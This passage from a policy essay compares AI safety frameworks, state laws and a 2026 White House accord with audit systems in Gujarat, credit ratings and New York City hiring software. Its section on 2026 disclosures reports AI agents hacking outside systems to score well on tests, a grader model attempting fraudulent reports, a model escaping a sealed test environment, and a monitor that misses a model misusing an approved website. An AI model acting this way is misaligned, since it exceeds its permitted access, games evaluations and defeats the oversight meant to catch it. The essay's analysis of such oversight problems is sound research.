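Burnat and Davidson describe proxy compliance as the result when signals of safety are cheaper than safety itself. Their equations do not depend on that difference, though it is intuitive that a company that can win trust with a well-written report has less need to do the work. The numerical example gives openness and safety the same cost, and as long as the company still finds it worth selling the system, the cost of openness has no effect on its safety effort. In the model, stricter documentation requirements make the system safer, because the documents provide evidence. Raising the minimum standard from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example would cut the chance of harm from 37% to about 19%.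 Signals could plausibly crowd out safety if the same few staff had to produce both, or if impressive documents persuaded customers to stop looking, but the model includes neither possibility.

Some of its other assumptions fit frontier AI badly. Everyone in the model knows how risky the system is, whereas a frontier developer may not know and may prefer not to find out. The customer in the model suffers from the harm and so has a reason to monitor. That is realistic for a bank whose chatbot gives bad advice, but if criminals use an AI system to attack a hospital, the developer's business customers lose nothing. Monitoring would then be even weaker than in the example. On the other hand, the company in the model can't gain a reputation for candour, a limitation Burnat and Davidson acknowledge. A real developer might disclose more than the minimum to win trust, as some did in 2026.

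Burnat and Davidson cite Wang and colleagues' scores as consistent with the model. But those scores measure only what companies documented, so they can't show that companies with good documents neglected safety. A better test, which Burnat and Davidson also suggest, is whether companies' own results move closer to independent ones when outsiders gain more access.

### State laws that enforce company-written rules

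California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover certain topics, such as how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it uses outside assessors, but the company decides how to address them. If it makes a significant change to the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

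New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed that ban, leaving each company to decide how much risk is acceptable, as California does.

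These laws give companies a reason to promise little. Suppose one developer commits in its framework to let outsiders test every new model for four weeks before release, while a rival commits only to "consider external testing where appropriate". If both allow one week, only the first has broken its framework, so the law would penalise the company that made the more useful promise, even though both did the same amount of testing. That company's lawyers will probably recommend the rival's wording next time.

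Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would also punish companies for breaking their own rules, but only rules that a regulator had approved. California and New York do not require this approval. An attorney general could still argue in court that a very vague framework fails to cover what the law requires, but going to court is slower and less certain than refusing to approve the framework.

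The fines are also small. The company in the earlier example stood to gain $200 million, so a $1 million fine would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. The laws may do more to expose problems. An employee who knows that a published statement is false has something specific to report, and a company that weakens its framework has to explain why in public. Because the frameworks cover the same topics, customers and journalists can also more easily see which company promises least. It is uncertain whether they will care enough to press companies to be less vague.

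### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new name for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord.

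The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports at length, sets out four layers of "controls and audits":

| Layer | What the company agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking other systems |
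| Internal checking | Give a team inside the company the power to make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside assessment | Bring in an independent auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of the board receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company fixes any problems |

The accord is voluntary. It allows that governments might later turn the four layers into law, and the companies say they are committed to the layers either way. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

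On paper, this goes further than the 2023 commitments because it covers training as well as release and assigns follow-up to someone outside management. But the signatories again created no body to check whether they comply. The outside assessor's findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes reporting them to a regulator.

The accord also does not specify who may carry out the assessments. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes it as saying that each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, objects that the accord does not define independence, set qualifications or deal with conflicts of interest. Desai warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could meet the same commitment with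 assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, or agree with its assessor to leave out the worst risks.

Schellman sells AI assessments, so it would profit from some of the remedies Desai recommends, such as minimum qualifications and accreditation. Even so, the accord does have a gap, because nothing in it prevents developers from paying their own assessors or replacing those whose findings they dislike.

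A careful and independent assessor could still miss the main danger, because under the accord assessors check only whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company designs a monitor to catch models that send data to unknown websites, and a model instead misuses an approved website, the monitor has still worked as intended. An assessor limited to that question has much the same problem as the auditors who certified chemical companies' management systems.

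The federal government's review process for frontier models is also voluntary, and outsiders could not read its rules. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates of AI regulation asked Trump to publish the framework behind his June executive order on these reviews. Without the framework, they could not compare what the government asked for with what the companies did.

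### What the companies disclosed in 2026

The accord's clause about hacking followed incidents that summer in which AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments. In the most serious incident, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to do better on a cybersecurity test.

OpenAI did not behave afterwards like a company determined to hide such incidents. It set up a public page of reports, which listed 19 incidents by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The first six reports described incidents from training and evaluation, most of which outsiders would have had little chance of discovering. When it published them, OpenAI also said that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep expanding at full speed for much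 longer (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*). It later paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Such a pause gives up some of the gain from an early release, so a company that cared only about that gain would avoid it.

Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also publishes how often its models misbehave in tests. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sealed test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment designed so that it could not complete the task without escaping.

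The timing reflects less well on OpenAI, which promised a disclosure system only after researchers and journalists had reported one incident before it did. In the blog post announcing the system, OpenAI called its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. Once outsiders start finding incidents, silence becomes riskier and disclosure more attractive. That could explain why OpenAI started publishing incidents, but not why it included cases that nobody else was likely to find.

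Some of those affected learned very late. The Australian government did not hear until September about a June breach of one of its health-data sites, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The four reports that OpenAI added in October all concerned events in June, three of which the company did not discover until August or September. A duty to report promptly would have done nothing before OpenAI discovered those three events.

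OpenAI used AI models to grade other AI models, which was part of the problem. Forlini reports that in one of the June cases, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website, and the automated grader still marked some of its answers correct. In October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports. Bamberger worried about assumptions hidden in compliance software, but these graders could also misbehave. OpenAI says it has since improved its graders, extended its monitoring, and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

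Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the executives may have judged that the launch schedule mattered more than a danger to other people, which would be moral hazard. Or they may have taken the warnings for routine worries, as Bamberger's theory predicts.

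The public reports cover a small part of what happened. Mills's unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number may be less alarming than it sounds, because some of the testing was meant to provoke bad behaviour, most of the incidents had caused no known harm, and companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. At a rate of 1.5%, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents. But only the companies can separate the trivial cases from the serious ones. On 6 October, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported Altman's assurance that none of the incidents still to be disclosed was as severe as those already public, but outsiders had no way to check this.

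OpenAI's disclosure system is voluntary, so the company may leave out any incident it chooses. SB 53 would not require disclosure of most of these cases either. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but it defines them mainly as events that cause death or injury, or in which a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. An incident in which an agent copies hospital statistics from a government website without permission probably meets neither test.

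## Auditors paid by those they audit: Gujarat's factories and credit ratings

The September accord lets each AI company choose and pay the outside assessor who checks its controls. Auditors in many industries work on these terms, and Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warn that AI audits could inherit the resulting conflicts of interest. It is usually hard to tell how far the terms distort an auditor's report, because nobody repeats the auditor's measurements. The best causal evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The economists changed how pollution auditors got their work and their pay, and had someone repeat the auditors' measurements.

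### How Gujarat's factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were failing to control pollution. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

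The system had formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running. This rotation did not keep auditors honest, probably because each new firm had the same reason to please the factory that hired it.

Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors were not doing the work. Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, for an audit. Carrying out a full audit of a textile factory, the type that made up about nine in ten of those in the trial, cost roughly 40,000 rupees. An auditor who took every reading at the going price would have lost around 16,000 rupees. The regulator hardly looked at the reports because it did not believe them. Factory owners then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that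 the regulator ignored the results, but they lost.

### The trial

The economists and the regulator worked with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

| Change | How it worked | What it was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
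| Random assignment | The economists drew an auditor for each factory, which had to accept the choice | Stop factories from seeking a lenient auditor or dismissing a strict one |
| Fixed fee from a central pool | Every auditor received 45,000 rupees per audit from money raised for the study | Cover the cost of real measurements, and separate pay from results |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days later | Expose invented readings |
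| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000 | Make accuracy profitable |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some factories still under the old rules, so the economists could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

The readings for airborne particles show how auditors cheated. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. The colleges found that 59% of the factories exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. That makes sense if auditors were writing down numbers without measuring anything, since a figure just under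 the limit satisfied the rule and did not look suspiciously good.

The pattern was similar across all the pollutants:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still reported too many particle readings just below the limit.

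The improvement came from auditors changing how they reported, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. This is hard to reconcile with the view, which they attribute to Max Bazerman and colleagues, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot psychologically stay impartial. Someone who writes down a measurement nobody took presumably knows it. But psychology may matter more when an assessor has to judge whether a company's safety culture is adequate, because that judgment leaves more room for honest self-deception than a simple pollution reading does.

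### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the economists measured pollution at the factories again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at those that had been under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* (2018), a summary from the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

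The regulator's penalties explain why. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% of cases where a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold. Honest audits raised *p*, the chance of detection, for every factory, but *F*, the penalty, was large only for the worst polluters, so they were the ones that cleaned up.

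The size of the average effect depends on a few extremely dirty factories. Capping the highest 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were genuine because other samples from the same factories were also very polluted. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth $7,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

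### Why the trial cannot say which part worked

Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so the trial shows that the combination worked but not how much each part contributed. Testing the parts separately would have required a group for random assignment alone, another for back-checks alone and so on, and 473 factories were too few for that. The trial therefore doesn't show whether one part would work by itself, such as the pooled payment that some reformers propose for AI assessors.

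The parts of the reform probably depend on one another. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business even with back-checks. If the regulator assigned auditors but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, auditors could not afford to take the readings. A higher fee alone would also do little, because taking and analysing the samples properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Without some risk of discovery, most auditors would have earned more by keeping the increase and skipping the tests.

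There is weaker evidence that pay for accuracy and back-checks each improved reporting. The pollution that auditors reported under the new rules jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Nobody randomised that change, so something else may have contributed. For example, the economists explained the bonus by showing each auditor how accurate its first-year readings had been, and learning that their accuracy was being measured may itself have changed how auditors reported. The evidence for back-checks is also tentative. Under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a surprise back-check at one factory reported more accurately at others.

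In 2015 the regulator extended the reform to the whole state. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors at random and that factories pay a fixed price. Its account does not mention back-checks or bonuses for accuracy, which may have produced much of the trial's effect.

*Other important issues* (2022), a chapter of the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's review of Gujarat's air-pollution controls, gives some reason for concern. The national auditor examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that the auditors' air readings did not match those from the regulator's inspections and from automatic monitors. The state did not publish the reports. It had also cut the regulator's posts from 728 to 505 in 2018, while the number of factories grew. These findings don't show that the old dishonesty had returned, because the chapter does not report whether the auditors' readings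 were higher or lower than the others. The plants also included refineries and power stations, while the trial covered small and medium-sized factories.

India adopted random selection of environmental auditors nationally in August 2025. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article by two law students in Law and Other Things, criticises the new rules for not requiring publication of the audits. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails. The students argue that this makes audits only advisory and, when the factory belongs to the state, replaces one possible source of bias with another.

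### Ratings paid for by the borrower

Credit rating agencies had much more to lose from a bad reputation than Gujarat's auditors did. A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and AAA is the safest grade. Under the "issuer-pays" system, which dates from the 1970s, the organisation selling the bond pays for its rating. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the business. Some regulations let investment managers buy only highly rated bonds.

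According to *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), before the financial crisis a credit rating agency usually told the issuer what rating it proposed, and collected its full fee only if the issuer decided to publish that rating. A disappointed issuer could try another agency.

A bank could also change the bond to get the rating it wanted. In structured finance, a bank pools thousands of loans and sells the right to the repayments in slices. The bottom slice takes the first losses, which protects the slices above it. If the top slice fell short of AAA, the bank could add more protection below it and ask for the rating again. Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006 as this business grew. An analyst at one of the agencies wrote in an April 2007 email that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

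### How shopping biases honest assessments

Shopping can bias the published ratings even if every agency is honest, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Take a dangerous product and three independent assessors, each of whom catches the danger 80% of the time. A firm that has to accept the verdict of one assessor gets a pass 20% of the time. A firm free to try all three and publish only the best result fails only if all three catch the danger, so its chance of a pass is

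1 − 0.8³ = 1 − 0.512 ≈ 49%

With ten assessors to try, the firm's chance of getting at least one pass would be 89%. If it used three assessors and had to publish every result, its chance of showing three passes would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The same assessors therefore provide very weak or very strong protection, depending on whether the firm can choose which results to publish.

Requiring three passes would keep more safe products off the market, since assessors sometimes fail them by mistake. If each assessor wrongly fails a safe product 10% of the time, 27% of safe products would fail at least one of the three tests. The arithmetic holds only if the assessors' mistakes are unrelated. If all three used the same method and missed the same dangers, a second or third opinion would help neither a firm shopping for a pass nor the public.

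Skreta and Veldkamp used this effect in 2009 to explain why ratings became inflated when they did. Issuers had been paying for ratings for about 30 years, so payment alone could not explain a recent change. They argued that the assets had become more complex. Honest agencies give similar ratings to a simple bond, but their estimates of a complex one vary more, so the highest rating, which the issuer can choose, tends to be further above the correct one. If three unbiased estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one grade, the highest will on average be 0.85 of a grade too high. With a standard deviation of three grades, it will on average be about two and a half grades too high.

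### When agencies inflate ratings themselves

Bolton and colleagues let the agencies lie. In their model, an agency learns, with some error, whether an investment is good or bad. Some investors understand the agency's incentives and discount its ratings accordingly, while others take them at face value. If a bond with a good rating later defaults, the agency's reputation suffers. Put simply, an agency that thinks a bond is bad gains from rating it as good when

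*f* > *dR*

where *f* is the fee, *d* is the chance that the bond defaults, and *R* is the future profit the agency would then lose. Imagine a fee of $500,000, a 10% chance of default and $6 million of future profit at stake. Lying would cost the agency $600,000 on average, so it tells the truth. If a boom halves the chance of default, the expected cost drops to $300,000 and lying pays. A boom may also bring in more trusting investors, which makes a good rating more valuable to the issuer and lets the agency charge more for it.

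A second rating agency can make matters worse. Two published ratings would give investors more information than one, but the issuer can choose to buy only the more favorable rating. Bolton and colleagues find that, under a broad range of assumptions, investors and issuers together do better with one agency than with two. This result depends on some investors taking ratings at face value, because inflated ratings would not mislead investors who discounted them correctly.

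### Evidence from before 2008

John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied collateralised debt obligations (bonds backed by pools of other debts). As Bolton and colleagues report, they found that one agency often departed from its own model when deciding what share of a deal deserved an AAA rating. The adjustments nearly always raised that share. They grew from 6% of the deal in 2003 to 18.2% in 2007, and deals with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades. In the sample, which covered 1997 to 2007, 98.6% of the AAA slices did not meet the agency's stated standard for AAA.

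The agencies said they had made honest mistakes. Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress in October 2008 that its historical data and assumptions had led it to significantly underestimate what happened. This is partly true, since many people who did not sell ratings also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. But honest mistakes should not favor large customers. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan found that among mortgage-backed securities sold between 2004 and 2006, those from large issuers, which brought the agencies more business, lost more value than those from small issuers.

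Duflo and colleagues cite two further comparisons that also suggest incentives affect ratings. In later work, Griffin and Tang found that an agency's surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, was more accurate than the colleagues who handled new business. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

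The evidence that ratings shopping made things worse is mixed. Two studies of structured bonds found that deals with only one rating were downgraded more often and more severely, as expected if issuers had hidden less favourable opinions. Griffin and Tang found no such difference among collateralised debt obligations.

### Reputation as a discipline

Credit ratings failed even though the agencies had strong reasons to protect their reputations. The agencies argue that misleading investors would hurt their own business, because an issuer will not pay for a rating that nobody believes. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think reputation should work better in a market with only a few assessors. The rating business had only three large agencies, and Moody's had a great deal to lose, since its operating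 margin had been above 50% for six years.

One reason is that investors who bought AAA-rated securities, supposedly the safest, seem to have relied entirely on the agencies. Manuel Adelino studied the interest rates that investors demanded on new mortgage-backed securities. Higher rates predicted later trouble for slices rated below AAA, so buyers of those slices knew something about the risk beyond the rating. Rates on AAA slices did not predict later trouble.

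Regulation also gave rating agencies customers who needed ratings whether or not they trusted the agencies. In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service. Kisgen and Strahan found that its ratings then began to affect bond interest rates in a new way, but only where official status mattered. Some investors evidently wanted a rating that satisfied a rule. Gujarat's auditors also had customers who needed to satisfy a rule, and for more than a decade they sold reports that the regulator did not believe.

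Competition can weaken reputation as well. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied ordinary corporate bonds, where issuers have little opportunity to shop for ratings because S&P and Moody's both rate nearly all of them. As Fitch gained market share, ratings rose and became less reliable. In the inequality above, a new rival reduces *R* because an agency has less future profit to protect. Agencies may also exploit a good reputation. Jérôme Mathis, James McAndrews and Jean-Charles Rochet showed that an agency can profit by rating accurately until investors trust it and then selling inflated ratings.

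Legal penalties came only years after the crisis. Before it, American agencies had won most of the cases against them by arguing that ratings were opinions and therefore free speech. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government and several states, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. By then, analysts and managers had long since received the bonuses they earned during the boom, and the same three agencies still dominated the market.

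### Attempts to change who pays and who chooses

In June 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the three agencies under which issuers of structured bonds would pay for an initial review whether or not they used the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate a rating, because it is paid either way. An issuer could still hide a bad rating and try another agency, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to publish every rating that an issuer requests. Issuers might still get around that rule by informally asking agencies what rating to expect before requesting one. A guaranteed fee also gives the agency less reason to spend money on careful analysis, so someone would have to check its methods.

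A more radical proposal resembled the random assignment in Gujarat. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker to create a board, supervised by the SEC, that would choose which agency gave each structured bond its first rating. Issuers could still have bought further ratings, but they could not have avoided the one from the agency the board chose. The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC only to study the plan. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion the following year, but it never set up the board.

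Critics of the plan feared that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved, and that agencies guaranteed a share of the work would stop trying to improve. The Gujarat trial, published in 2013, gives some reason to doubt the second worry, since its auditors also had guaranteed work and became more accurate. But a college could repeat their measurements within days, and the auditors faced these back-checks and later received bonuses based on them. A second rating agency could repeat the analysis of a mortgage bond just as quickly, and might catch an analyst who had ignored the first agency's own model. But if both agencies made the same mistake about house prices, nobody would know until borrowers began to default, which could take years.

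## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to make companies commission independent audits of commercial AI software. The law covers programs that help employers decide whom to hire or promote, and auditors check whether the programs treat men and women, or people of different races, differently. As with bond ratings, someone with an interest in the result chooses and pays the auditor. This may be the employer or, in a developer-pays arrangement, the vendor that built the software. A biased hiring program is much less dangerous than a frontier model, but the law has been in force long enough for researchers and state officials to see how employers, auditors and the regulator behaved under it.

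### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen people with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. Fines are up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

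Under the department's 2023 rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Suppose two banks license the same program for scoring applications. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, so the law applies. The second gives the score 30% and the interviews 35% each, so the law doesn't apply. Each bank decides for itself whether the law applies, and an applicant can't see the weights.

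The rules define an independent auditor mainly by listing who is disqualified. They exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The employer or vendor may still choose the auditor, pay the fee and hire someone else the next year. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

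Scholars had already raised these problems. Raji and colleagues pointed out that people often call a hired consultant's audit "third-party" even though the consultant depends on the client for payment. In one of their examples, the hiring software vendor HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, and HireVue's control over publication led to conflicting accounts of the results. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, drew on a survey of people who audit AI systems and recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and possibly accreditation of auditors. New York required audits and disclosure but not accreditation.

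### The impact ratio, and what it misses

Most of the required audit is arithmetic. If a tool selects people for the next stage of hiring, the auditor divides the number selected from each group by the number who applied. This gives the group's selection rate. Dividing that rate by the rate of the most selected group gives the impact ratio. The city's rules include an example with these figures:

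| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 51.7% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50.0% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49.0% | 0.95 |
| Black | 390 | 170 | 43.6% | 0.84 |

For Black applicants, the ratio is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. Under the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, a program that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer that published this figure and gave the required notices could keep using the program without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

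A ratio above 0.8 can still be misleading if the audit leaves people out. In the first example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race the employer did not know, and the auditor excluded them. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would fall just below 0.8. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They concluded that such missing data could often conceal a breach of the four-fifths rule.

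Another problem is that the ratios are unstable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, a selection rate 0.79 times that of white men. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may therefore omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though they must still report the group's size and selection rate. This is statistically sensible, but the audits then provide the least information about some of the groups most exposed to discrimination.

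If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median. But employers often interview only the top few. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer then interviews the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

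Employers may also pool their data. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, its ratio there is 0.6. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 70 of 100 women at a second employer, the combined ratio is 1.0. Each employer can rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data, even if the two were hiring for different jobs.

The required calculations also leave out age and disability, and do not test whether the program picks people who do the job well. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could do much more than the minimum, but a client who only wants to comply has little reason to pay for it.

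The minimum the law requires is simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their auditing company, Eticas.ai, built to do this. The program is a technology of compliance in Bamberger's sense. They list the law's metrics, data requirements and coverage of demographic groups among the problems that other cities should address.

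### Why a missing audit proves nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers verified what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

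The 95% of employers without a published audit may not all have broken the law. An employer might not use such software, or might use it in a way that the rules exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have posted the audit where nobody could find it, or received a bad result and kept it private. Only some of these would be violations, and an outsider can't tell which explanation applies, so Wright and colleagues could count the employers that had complied but not those that had broken the law. They call this problem "null compliance".

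Of the 26 employers that answered enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some may well have been right. The sample was mostly employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent employers of shop or warehouse staff, who might use screening software differently. Still, Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. Such software often includes AI, though not always of a kind the law covers.

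Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from employers' published audits were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, break that rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed from its website an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

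Employers have a financial reason to hide a poor result, because a rejected applicant could use it as evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose publishing the audit adds a 5% chance of a case costing $5 million, for an expected cost of $250,000. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for withholding an audit at $547,500 a year. If the city has a 10% chance of discovering the violation, the expected fine is less than $55,000, so an employer that cares only about money will keep the audit private. Employers may have less to fear from federal agencies since April 2025, when President Trump told them to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

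Like ratings shopping, selective publication makes results look better than they are, even if every auditor is honest. Some auditors may also have reported false figures, but nobody can know how often because nobody did back-checks like those in Gujarat.

### What the auditors said

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Most of the auditors supported the law's aims but thought it worked badly. Some who knew how the city drafted the law blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers for its narrow definition of a covered tool. Clients often began by asking whether they needed an audit.

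Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor often holds the data and may refuse to share it, citing trade secrets or confidentiality agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. The rules also give little guidance on which records to use. The same auditor said it would be easy, though dishonest, to choose rows from a client's data that would give "stellar results". The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said some auditors still inferred them from names. One client with no data on sex had assumed that half its applicants were women, because about half of Americans are.

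The auditors disagreed about what independence required. Some prepared a client's data before an audit or advised it on how to improve the results. Two pointed out that American law forbids financial auditors to sell certain other services to the companies they audit, and two thought that the fee itself might compromise independence. Others said that working closely with clients improved audits, because many clients kept poor records. According to Groves and colleagues, some employers had their early audits done in-house, reasoning that a different department counted as independent. The city's rules exclude anyone who works for the employer, so these audits broke the existing rules.

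These interviews show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Several auditors declined to take part, and those who did may have been more willing to describe a competitor's bad practices than their own. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports similar complaints from Ireland and Britain, where two of the 15 industry professionals interviewed mentioned financial pressure on auditors to sign off on compliance.

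### A regulator that waits for complaints

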